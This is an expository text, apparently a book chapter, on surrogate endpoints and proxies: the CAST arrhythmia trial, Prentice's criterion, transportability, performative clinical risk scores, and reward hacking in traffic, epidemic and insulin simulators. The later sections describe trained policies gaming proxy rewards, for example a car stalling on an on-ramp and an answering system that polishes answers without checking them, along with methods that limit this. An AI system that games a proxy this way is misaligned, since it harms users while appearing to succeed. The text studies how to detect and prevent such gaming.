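The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study with encouraging results and then a full trial, known as CAST. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes the design. Twenty-seven centres began enrolling in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients. All had survived a heart attack and still had at least six early beats an hour. Before randomisation, each patient openly took a trial drug to see whether it suppressed the early beats. Only those who responded then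 received either a drug or a placebo, without knowing which. The trial was therefore a favourable test of the proxy, because everyone in the drug group had already shown an improvement in M.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim data and found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, after an average of ten months, was:

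| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3 percent) | 26 (3.5 percent) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-lethal problems such as fainting and runs of fast heartbeats were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder side effects would have had no warning. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people.

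The fault could still have lain with the two drugs rather than the proxy. The trial continued as CAST-II with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who had more to gain from suppression. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients without it. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, a difference that chance could easily explain. Like the first two drugs, moricizine suppressed the irregular beats without saving lives.

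Selection diagrams did not exist in 1987, but one is easy to supply for the trial:

```
S → A            doctors start to prescribe the drug
A → M            the drug suppresses early beats
A → Y            the drug affects survival in some other way
X → M, X → Y     heart damage causes both early beats and death
M → Y            early beats may set off a fatal arrhythmia
```

The evidence for the proxy was that patients with more early beats died more often. After conditioning on M, two paths between S and Y are open. One is S → A → Y, which bypasses M. The other is S → A → M ← X → Y, which is opened by conditioning on M. A patient whose early beats are rare because of a drug may have a much more damaged heart than a patient whose early beats are rare anyway. Recording the heart damage X closes this second path but leaves S → A → Y open. To close it, doctors would have needed death rates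 among patients on the drug, which the trial was meant to measure.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in the same year that the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. A surrogate is a variable for which a test of "the treatments do not differ in M" is also a valid test of "the treatments do not differ in Y". To make this usable, Prentice required that the death rate at any time be independent of treatment, given the history of the surrogate up to then. Leaving out time, the condition is

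```
P(y | m, a) = P(y | m)     for every treatment a in the comparison
```

M must also carry some information about Y, and the analyst has to rule out the unusual case in which a treatment's effects on M exactly cancel out in the average risk. In the diagram, the criterion requires M to separate the treatment from the outcome. When S points only at A, this makes M S-admissible in the sense needed for a prediction.

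Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, smoking histories might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but they would be useless for comparing preventive pills.

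The criterion can hold for one drug and fail for the next, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2 percent of heart patients with few early beats die within a year, compared with 10 percent of those with many. Without treatment, 20 percent of patients have few early beats, and 8.4 percent of all patients die. An older drug raises the share with few early beats to 70 percent and does nothing else, so 4.4 percent die and the criterion holds. A newer drug raises the share to 90 percent, which should cut deaths to 2.8 percent if the surrogate is reliable. But the newer drug also adds six percentage points to everyone's risk by a separate route, so 8.8 percent die, slightly more than with no treatment, even though any amount of data on the older drug would have supported the surrogate.

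Even for a fixed set of treatments, a good surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considered whether "advanced" breast cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are hardly ever fatal, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of dying from it is the same whether or not she was screened.

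When a trial has measured both M and Y, statisticians can check the criterion by adding M to a regression of Y on the treatment and seeing whether the treatment's coefficient falls to zero. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that later work found this check too weak to support causal claims. One reason, shown in the diagram, is that treated and untreated patients with the same M may differ in heart damage, which can mask a direct harm from the drug or create the appearance of one. A small trial can also fail to detect a nonzero coefficient.

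### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate correlates positively with the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways this can happen.

A drug with a direct effect, like the newer drug above, harms patients by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Confounding means that a common cause produces the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose heart damage causes both early beats and death, while the early beats are slightly protective. Patients with more early beats would still die at a higher rate, but a drug that suppressed these beats would remove the protection.

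In VanderWeele's remaining route, a drug may improve the surrogate in people who benefit little from the change and worsen it in people who are harmed a lot. This requires no bypass or common cause. Suppose the risk of death depends only on the number of early beats: 2 percent at 10 an hour, 4 percent at 40 and 40 percent at 100. If a thousand patients each have 40 early beats an hour, 40 of them will die without treatment. A drug lowers the rate to 10 an hour in 800 of the patients and raises it to 100 in the other 200.

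| | Patients | Beats per hour | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Treated, beats fall | 800 | 10 | 16 |
| Treated, beats rise | 200 | 100 | 80 |

The average of M falls from 40 beats an hour to 28, while deaths rise from 40 to 96. Since fewer beats are better for every patient here, the mistake was to summarise M by its average.

CAST doesn't show which route the drugs took. But heart damage that only inflated the correlation could not explain why more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, because randomisation spread the damage evenly across the groups. The drugs did harm either by another path or through the beats themselves, by one of the other two routes.

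One way to avoid confounding is to compare patients whose surrogate would respond in the same way. Each patient has two potential values of M, one under each treatment, and principal stratification groups patients by that pair. According to *Informed decision‐making*, Frangakis and Rubin, who invented the method, count a variable as a surrogate only if the treatment affects the outcome solely in people whose surrogate it affects. But a trial reveals only one of each patient's two values. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, point out that, as a result, the data in many settings don't determine the comparisons within groups. They see this as part of the reason clinical research is "littered with failed surrogates".

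### Ruling out the paradox

Some conditions rule out the paradox without any knowledge of hidden causes. Let higher values of M and Y both be better, and compare a treatment (a = 1) with a control (a = 0) in a randomised trial. The treatment cannot worsen the average outcome if all of these hold:

- For every threshold m, at least as many treated as control patients have a surrogate above m.
- Among control patients, the average outcome never falls as the surrogate rises.
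- At each value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well on average as control patients.

The proof takes one line for each step:

```
E[Y | do(1)] = Σ_m E[Y | a=1, m] P(m | a=1)
             ≥ Σ_m E[Y | a=0, m] P(m | a=1)     (treated do at least as well at each m)
             ≥ Σ_m E[Y | a=0, m] P(m | a=0)     (M shifts up, and Y rises with M)
             = E[Y | do(0)]
```

Randomisation justifies the equalities at the top and bottom. The proof holds even if heart damage affects both M and Y, because it uses only averages that a trial can observe. The condition on treated patients is weaker than Prentice's criterion because it allows the treatment to have a direct effect on the outcome, provided that treated patients do no worse than untreated patients at each value of M.

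The drug that lowered beats from 40 to 28 on average fails the threshold condition because it pushed a fifth of patients above 40 beats an hour, when none had been there before. A trial that measures only M can catch this by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. The other conditions involve Y, and a team that has already measured Y under the new treatment no longer needs a surrogate. Without that measurement, the team must assume that a pattern from earlier treatments will hold for the new one. The conditions therefore protect against a careless reading of trial data but don't solve the problem of transport.

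### When a marker becomes a target

Pearl and Bareinboim describe how using a surrogate can itself change the population. In their example, a long drug trial in one city shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease well enough to stand in for it. Once doctors accept cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint, drug makers rush to sell substances that lower it. Cholesterol levels then change, both in general and among patients taking the original drug, so the "new population" is the same city at a later date.

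Suppose investigators now want the original drug's effect on heart disease under the new conditions, without another long trial. They can observe who takes the drug and what happens to cholesterol. Pearl and Bareinboim derive the formula

```
P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(y | do(a), m) P*(m | a)
```

The old trial gives the rate of heart disease at each cholesterol level among people assigned the drug, and new observations give the current distribution of cholesterol among people taking it. For example, suppose 4 percent of treated patients with low cholesterol developed heart disease in the trial, as did 12 percent of those with high cholesterol. If the drug brought three quarters of the trial's patients to a low level, their overall rate was 6 percent. If it now does so for only half, the rate becomes 8 percent.

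The diagram for this formula has the arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y, with S pointing only at M, so only cholesterol's response to the drug has changed. The formula allows hidden factors that influence both who takes the drug and who gets heart disease, because the old trial randomised treatment. But no hidden factor may influence both drug-taking and cholesterol, or the observed P*(m | a) would differ from the effect of assigning the drug. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomised trial measuring only M would remove this requirement. There must also be no hidden common cause of cholesterol and heart disease. If there were one, conditioning on M would open a path from S to Y.

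The formula can hold even when the drug directly affects the outcome, which Prentice's criterion generally rules out. The old trial measured heart disease in people on that same drug, so P(y | do(a), m) already includes its side effects. This term is missing for a drug whose effect on Y nobody has tested. If the new cholesterol-lowering substances have their own side effects on the heart, S also points at Y and the formula fails. The example that motivates the formula involves a rush of new products, so it could easily violate the formula's assumptions.

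In *External Validity and Transportability* (2011), Pearl and Bareinboim defined M as a surrogate for Y if observing M in the target population lets investigators transport the effect of A on Y there without measuring Y again, whatever mechanism caused M to vary. They argued that a surrogate should predict effects robustly when outside conditions change, and that Prentice's definition and the one based on principal stratification are inadequate because they leave such changes out. Of these definitions, Pearl and Bareinboim's is the closest to what a safety team needs from a proxy. It is also demanding, because "whatever mechanism" covers ways of changing M that nobody has thought of yet.

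### Combining surrogacy with transport

Often the trial and the outcome data come from separate studies. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, studied cases where experiments measured only a surrogate, while an observational dataset records the treatment, surrogate and outcome together. In their simplest example,

```
P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(y | a, m) P(m | do(a))
```

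The experiment gives the treatment's effect on the surrogate, M, and the observational data give the outcome for each combination of treatment and M. This works if, apart from the treatment's own effects, treatment and outcome are independent given M. For more complicated diagrams, the method treats each experiment as coming from a separate population, with selection nodes on the variables that the experiment neither measured nor randomised. The existing transportability algorithm can then look for a formula for the treatment's effect on the outcome. The method still needs outcome data from some people who received the treatment.

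At first, there is no outcome data from people who have received a new vaccine. *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (2024) therefore combines outcome risks from untreated people in an observational study with surrogate measurements from a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval. Its example is a vaccine against Group B Streptococcus, a bacterium that can cause severe illness in newborn babies. The calculation assumes that the surrogate fully captures the vaccine's effect (surrogacy) and that untreated people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk in the observational study and the trial (transport). The roadmap treats both assumptions as probably false and uses a bias function for each to specify how far it may be from the truth. The result is a deliberately cautious lower bound on the vaccine's benefit.

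Suppose antibody levels imply 1 infection per 1,000 vaccinated babies and 4 per 1,000 unvaccinated ones, a reduction of 75 percent. If we allow for vaccinated babies being up to twice as likely to fall ill as their antibody levels imply, the reduction could be as low as 50 percent, which a regulator may still find good enough. But the data at hand can't be used to determine how large the allowance should be, and before 1989 few cardiologists would have chosen one large enough to cover the harm encainide caused. A surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of a later outcome, depends on the same two assumptions.

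### Outcome trials across several treatments

Medicine's main protection against bad surrogates is that someone eventually measures Y. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* credits unexpected trial results with restricting the use of flecainide and with the widespread use of beta-blockers in heart failure. Outcome trials have therefore corrected false expectations of harm as well as of benefit.

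Measuring Y for several treatments is much more useful than measuring it many times for one. Each trial that records both M and Y shows how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome. With results from a dozen such trials, statisticians can see whether treatments that improve M usually improve Y, and how large the exceptions are. The next drug may still be an exception, particularly if it works in a new way, but its developers have some idea of how likely that is.

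Outcome trials also have limits. CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended its result to people with other heart conditions without direct evidence. Here the S node points at X, the patient's condition, not the drug. CAST also came late, since flecainide had been on the market for two years when enrolment began.

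Most AI evaluations check the proxy on a single model's output, so they have nothing comparable to a series of drug trials. The 17 policies that Malik and colleagues trained with different reward models come closer, since each one pairs a proxy's test accuracy with the result of training on it. But the researchers measured how well the policies performed on tests, and nobody followed up the people who used them. CAST took nearly two years to show that encainide and flecainide were harmful, and developers would probably have replaced a language model before a follow-up of that length was finished.

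## Clinical risk scores after they start to guide treatment

A clinical risk score can lose its validity even though nobody is trying to improve it. Such scores use a patient's features to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, such as a heart attack or septic shock. Developers fit them to old records, in which doctors had already changed some outcomes by treating some patients and not others. Once doctors start to treat according to the score, that pattern of treatment changes.

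Let X be the patient's features, A the treatment, M the predicted risk and Y the outcome. The base policy is the doctors' old habits, and the new policy is what they do when they can see M. A selection diagram for the change, drawn here for illustration, has these arrows:

```
X → M            the model computes the score from the features
X → A            doctors choose a treatment by looking at the patient
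M → A            after release, they also look at the score
X → Y, A → Y     features and treatment both affect the outcome
S → A            release changes how doctors choose
```

Conditioning on X leaves the path S → A → Y open, so the risk given features alone doesn't transfer. Conditioning on A as well blocks it. The formula for the risk under a treatment policy π shows the same thing:

```
P(y | x; π) = Σ_a π(a | x) P(y | x, a)
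```

Suppose patients with certain features have a 10 percent risk of dying if doctors treat them and a 40 percent risk otherwise. Doctors used to treat 80 percent of them, so the records show a risk of 16 percent, and a model that learns this figure is accurate. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with a predicted risk above 20 percent. Nobody in this group gets it any more, so their risk rises to 40 percent, even though the risks with and without treatment are the same as before.

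Recording the treatment is not enough if doctors also consider frailty, which affects survival but isn't in the records. Frailty then causes the same problem as smoking did in the aspirin example, and the hospital has to record it too, as Z, so that X, A and Z together form an S-admissible set.

### Deployment as a causal domain shift

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, use one causal model for the hospital with and without the score. A node for deployment switches between the two settings, as S does here. Let S = 0 mean that doctors don't see the score and S = 1 that they do. A hospital may want to know:

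- the deployment effect, which is the average outcome with the score minus the average outcome without it;
- the retraining effect, which is the same difference between a new version of the score and the current one;
- the baseline risk, E[Y | X; S = 0], which is each patient's risk if doctors didn't see the score.

An alarm should report the baseline risk if doctors have an effective treatment that they want to use sparingly. Boeken and colleagues prove that all these questions reduce to one problem, which can't be solved with records of X and Y from a single setting. The hospital could solve it by measuring outcomes in both settings, but it may not want to release a score before knowing how the score affects patients.

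Their solution is to measure everything in the second setting except the outcome. Before release, the hospital shows the score to one doctor and records which treatment that doctor would choose, while a colleague who hasn't seen the score decides the actual treatment. After release, it can ask doctors for a decision before showing them the score. The hospital then estimates the missing outcomes by repeated regression. In the example, suppose doctors who have seen the score would treat only 30 percent of the group.

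1. Using the existing records, fit a model of the outcome given features, treatment and any other recorded causes. Here it gives a risk of 10 percent with treatment and 40 percent without.
2. Apply that model to the patients whose intended treatments the hospital recorded. This gives 30 percent of them an estimated risk of 10 percent and the rest a risk of 40 percent.
3. Average these estimates to get the overall risk after release, which is 31 percent, compared with 16 percent before. To get a risk score for the new setting, run a second regression of the estimates on the features alone.

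The final score needs only X, so doctors can use it before they choose a treatment. After release, the hospital can use the same procedure in reverse to recover the baseline risk. It fits the first model to current records and applies it to the treatments that doctors choose before they see the score.

The method assumes that the score affects patients only through the recorded treatment, and that the records include every common cause of treatment and outcome that would otherwise confound the estimate. No one can test these assumptions before release, because there are no outcomes from the new setting yet. The records must also cover the treatments doctors would choose in the new setting, and doctors must do what they say they would do. One patient's score must not affect another patient, which may be false when intensive care beds are scarce.

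The features must also stay the same. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a hospital model, BEACON, for which this may not hold. BEACON predicts circulatory and respiratory failure, and its scores depend partly on how recently doctors ordered laboratory tests, so a falling score may only mean that the results are old. If doctors find the low score reassuring and order fewer tests, the score S affects the features X as well as the treatment A.

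Boeken and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulation. One feature determines each person's baseline risk. A model predicts that risk, and doctors treat anyone whose score exceeds one half, which always prevents the bad outcome. Using the score cuts the share of people who have the bad outcome from about half to 1 in 33. The developers then retrain the model on the new data, in which the people at highest risk look safe because doctors treated them. The retrained model gives these people low scores, so doctors stop treating them, and the rate returns to about half.

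Repeated regression estimated a deployment effect of −0.47 and a retraining effect of +0.47, so a hospital using it would have released the first model and rejected the second. But the simulation is weak evidence that the method works on real records. The printed formula gives a rate of about 0.22 after release, so the reported 1 in 33 probably comes from a steeper risk curve. A bigger problem is that the regression has to extrapolate to combinations of patient and treatment that never occurred. Nobody in the simulation gets the treatment before release, and afterwards exactly the patients above the threshold get it. Real hospital records may include more of these combinations, because doctors often disagree about similar patients.

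### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Researchers look for models that are accurate on the data that result from their use, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, or that stay the same when developers retrain them on those data. Accuracy of this kind can be a poor goal, because a sepsis alarm is most useful when doctors act on its warnings and prevent the sepsis it predicted. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

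### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied the opposite case, in which the predictions come true because doctors acted on them. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, since it has side effects. It decides to keep treating those with the best chance of surviving six months. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

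The usual measure of how well a model separates patients is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when there are only two groups of patients, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who are in the good-prognosis group and the share of deaths that are in the other group.

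The AUC can improve while patients do worse. In an invented example, the centre has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 60 percent survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 percent survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it. The centre used to give everyone radiotherapy.

| | Predicted survival | Survivors before release | Survivors after release |
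|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (500) | 60 percent | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing (500) | 40 percent | 200 | 100 |
| All patients | | 500 | 400 |
| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Before release, 60 percent of survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 percent of those who died had fast-growing ones. After release, the shares are 75 and 67 percent, so the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hundred more patients die, all in the group the model ranked lower, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better. The proxy's measured accuracy improves here, unlike in the surrogate paradox.

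Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, where the old policy treated everyone or no one. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, models could be both without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC could rise by more than 0.1. Whether the new policy is harmful doesn't depend on how well the model did on historical data, including data from other hospitals.

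Something similar could happen wherever doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid treatment they expect to be futile. Their paper doesn't show that these scores have harmed anyone.

A calibration check compares predicted rates with observed ones. It would reveal a change at the cancer centre, where the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 percent did. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, doctors either treat everyone as before or have changed treatment only where it has no effect. Useful and harmful scores must therefore both lose their calibration.

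Retraining can then hide the harm. If the centre updates its model to predict 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumours, the model is calibrated again, its AUC is still 0.71, and the same patients still go without radiotherapy. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10 percent. A model predicts 9 percent for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts zero survival. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out whether it could save such patients.

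### Monitoring accuracy after release

A risk score can also become less accurate after release because the treatment it guides is working. Suppose that without treatment, 500 high-risk patients each have a 40 percent chance of a heart attack and 500 low-risk patients each have a 20 percent chance. The score that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.62. Doctors then treat the high-risk group and halve its risk. Heart attacks fall from 300 to 200, but both groups now have the same rate, so the AUC drops to 0.5. If the hospital withdrew the score because of its low AUC, heart attacks would rise back to 300.

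In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, only one group's treatment changes, so a change in AUC does reveal harm or benefit to someone who knows the old policy:

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
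| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

They recommend this only for looking back at scores that hospitals released without a proper evaluation. Most real policies were more complex than treating everyone or no one. They also point out that US and European regulators, in guidance published between 2021 and 2023, mostly planned to monitor predictive performance, which can't show whether a score is harmful or helpful.

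Some monitoring methods correct for treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, considered a score for the risk that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for patients with high scores, which prevents some of the returns and makes the score look too pessimistic. The monitor can estimate how accurate the score would be if every patient got the same care by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. For example, a patient who had a 10 percent chance of getting no follow-up, and got none, counts as ten patients.

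In the team's simulations, a monitor without this correction was the fastest to raise an alarm when the score deteriorated for all patients, partly because releasing the score had already lowered its apparent accuracy. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. But the correction works only if some patients get a treatment that a doctor following the score wouldn't choose. Such patients are more likely to be missing when the score is more accurate, presumably because doctors then follow it more closely. Randomising some treatments ensures that there are some. Even then, the monitor shows only whether the predictions are right for a given treatment, not whether patients are better off because doctors can see the predictions.

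Monitoring deaths and complications measures harm to patients more directly, but a change in a hospital's death rate after a score's release may be due to a new drug or a mild winter. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, therefore treat such monitoring as a warning system that can't establish what caused a change.

### Randomising access to the score

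Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether a score helps patients. The investigators randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals receive the score, then compare patient outcomes between those with it and those without. If individual patients were randomised instead, a doctor who saw scores for half of them might start to treat the other half differently. In the diagram, the trial randomises S, so it measures the deployment effect directly and nobody has to know which arrows lead from the score to the outcome.

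Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Fosset and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which doctors redefined in 2016. A trial running at the time would have had to change its outcome and its standard of care partway through. They prefer adaptive trials, in which investigators can add a new version of the model as an extra arm and stop using a version in any group of patients that it seems to harm. For a model already in use whose performance has declined, they suggest a stepped-wedge trial, in which clusters start using the corrected model at different, randomly chosen times.

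Developers can also build models for prediction under intervention, which estimate a patient's risk under each available treatment, P(y | do(a), x), instead of the risk under past treatment habits. At the cancer centre, such a model would show that radiotherapy raises survival from 20 to 40 percent for fast-growing tumours and does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the centre would know whom to keep treating. The estimates require either large randomised trials with detailed patient records or observational data with no hidden common causes of treatment and outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues still regard a cluster randomised trial as the best test of these models, because doctors may not follow the predictions.

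## Simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing

In medicine, the true outcome Y can take years to observe. In a simulator, researchers can write both the proxy M and Y as formulas, withhold Y from the training algorithm, and then measure how much of Y the trained policy lost. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) did this with simulators of traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing. It used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. M is the reward used in training, and Y is the true reward.

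| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy (M) | True reward (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merge onto a motorway, and the policy drives a few of them | Imitates a standard model of human driving | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes |
| A disease like COVID-19 spreads, and the policy sets the level of lockdown | Imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies | The true reward without political costs | Few infections and light restrictions, at low political cost |
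| A patient has type 1 diabetes, and the policy doses insulin | Imitates a standard automatic controller | Puts the monetary cost of treatment first | Low health risk from blood glucose |

M and Y were positively correlated under each base policy. Among ordinary drivers, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the algorithm trained on average speed alone, the automated car learned to stop on the on-ramp and stay there. Cars on the motorway no longer had to make room for merging traffic, so they drove faster and raised the average speed, while the cars stuck on the ramp waited indefinitely.

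The true rewards are negative, so they work like penalties. Training on the proxy made the penalty 25 times as large in traffic, 8 times as large in insulin dosing and more than twice as large in the epidemic.

Laidlaw and colleagues don't draw a selection diagram, but the earlier diagram for a trained policy, where S points only at A, fits all three simulators if we add an arrow from A at one step to X at the next. This arrow is needed because each action affects the next situation. As before, X and A together block every path from S to Y, but M alone doesn't.

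### Correlated proxies

To define a good proxy, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action over time:

```
μ_π(x, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(x_t = x, a_t = a; π)
```

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the reward of each pair weighted by this measure.

A proxy M is r-correlated with Y if their correlation is r > 0 over the pairs that the base policy π₀ visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower average Y than π₀. The base policy is a natural threshold because a team whose trained policy falls below it would have done better to skip the training.

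This definition lets M and Y disagree completely about behaviour that the base policy never shows, such as parking on an on-ramp. Stricter definitions exclude most real proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues, who found that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

A learned score can qualify too. If its mean squared error on the base policy's data is at most a tenth of the variance of Y, its correlation with Y on that data is at least 0.9.

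### A lower bound on the true outcome

The correlation r limits how much damage a new policy π₁ can do, provided that π₁ stays near the base policy's data. Write z_M and z_Y for the proxy and the outcome, each measured in standard deviations above its average under π₀. Let e = z_M − r·z_Y, which is the part of the proxy that the outcome doesn't explain. Under π₀, e has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². Its average under π₁ is

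```
E₁[e] = Σ μ₀ · e · (μ₁/μ₀ − 1)
      ≤ √(Σ μ₀ e²) · √(Σ μ₀ (μ₁/μ₀ − 1)²)     (Cauchy–Schwarz inequality)
      = √(1 − r²) · √χ²
```

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the two occupancy measures, and the sums run over all pairs of situation and action. If ΔM and ΔY are the changes in average proxy and average outcome, in the same standard deviations, then E₁[e] equals ΔM − r·ΔY. Rearranging gives the bound:

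```
ΔY ≥ (1/r) · (ΔM − √((1 − r²) · χ²))
```

- ΔM is the improvement that the team can see.
- 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the outcome doesn't explain. It is zero for a perfect proxy.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It equals the average squared weight that the base policy's cases need in order to represent π₁, minus one.
- Dividing by r converts the result from units of the proxy to units of the outcome.

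Dividing by a small r can't make a poor proxy look better, because ΔM is never larger than √χ². The highest possible guarantee is therefore (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², a factor of 0.5 when r is 0.8 and about 0.15 when r is 0.3.

The question-answering system that learned to polish its answers illustrates the bound. Let Y be the probability that an answer is right, which is 90 percent if the system checked it and 10 percent if not. Under the base policy, polish and Y have a correlation of 0.8. Keeping only the polished answers raises the share of polished answers from half to all, a gain of one standard deviation. Training the system to polish every answer produces the same gain.

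| | Keep only polished answers | Train for polish |
|---|---|---|
| Change in proxy (ΔM) | +1 | +1 |
| Divergence (χ²) | 1 | 9 |
| Lower bound on ΔY | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Actual ΔY | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The trained policy and the filtered answers both get a perfect proxy score, but their divergences differ. For the trained policy, the bound is (1/0.8) × (1 − √(0.36 × 9)), or −1.0. One standard deviation of Y is 40 percentage points here, so accuracy could fall from 50 percent to as low as 10 percent. Accuracy actually falls to 34 percent. For the filtered answers, the bound guarantees at least 70 percent accuracy, and actual accuracy is 82 percent.

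It does so only because the system logs its checks. If the team recorded only polish, it would calculate a divergence of 1 for both policies. The theorem holds only if the recorded situation and action are S-admissible.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

The bound suggests a training method, which is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the base policy's data:

```
average M under π₁ − λ√χ²,     where λ = σ_M √(1 − r²)
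```

Here σ_M is the standard deviation of the proxy under π₀. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's situation-action pairs from the base policy's. Its output estimates how much more often the new policy visits each pair. The algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy, updates the policy, and then trains the discriminator again on fresh runs.

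The researchers compared this occupancy penalty with a penalty on actions, which measures how differently the two policies act in the same situation. The table gives true rewards, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Each figure is the median of five training runs. For the penalty rows, the researchers used the best type and strength of penalty they tried.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
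|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the occupancy penalty, training on a flawed proxy improved on the base policy in every simulator. The improvement was about 85 percent as large as that from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, and about a fifth as large in the epidemic.

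They also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' visits, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. A pair that the new policy visits a thousand times as often adds about 7 to the KL average for each visit but about 1,000 to the χ² average. In these simulators, though, choosing between KL and χ² mattered less than choosing whether to penalize occupancy or actions. With the penalty on occupancy, the best results in traffic were −1.15 for χ² and −1.25 for KL, and the best in insulin dosing were −47.6 for χ² and −48.9 for KL. KL did slightly better in the epidemic.

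### Similar actions, different situations

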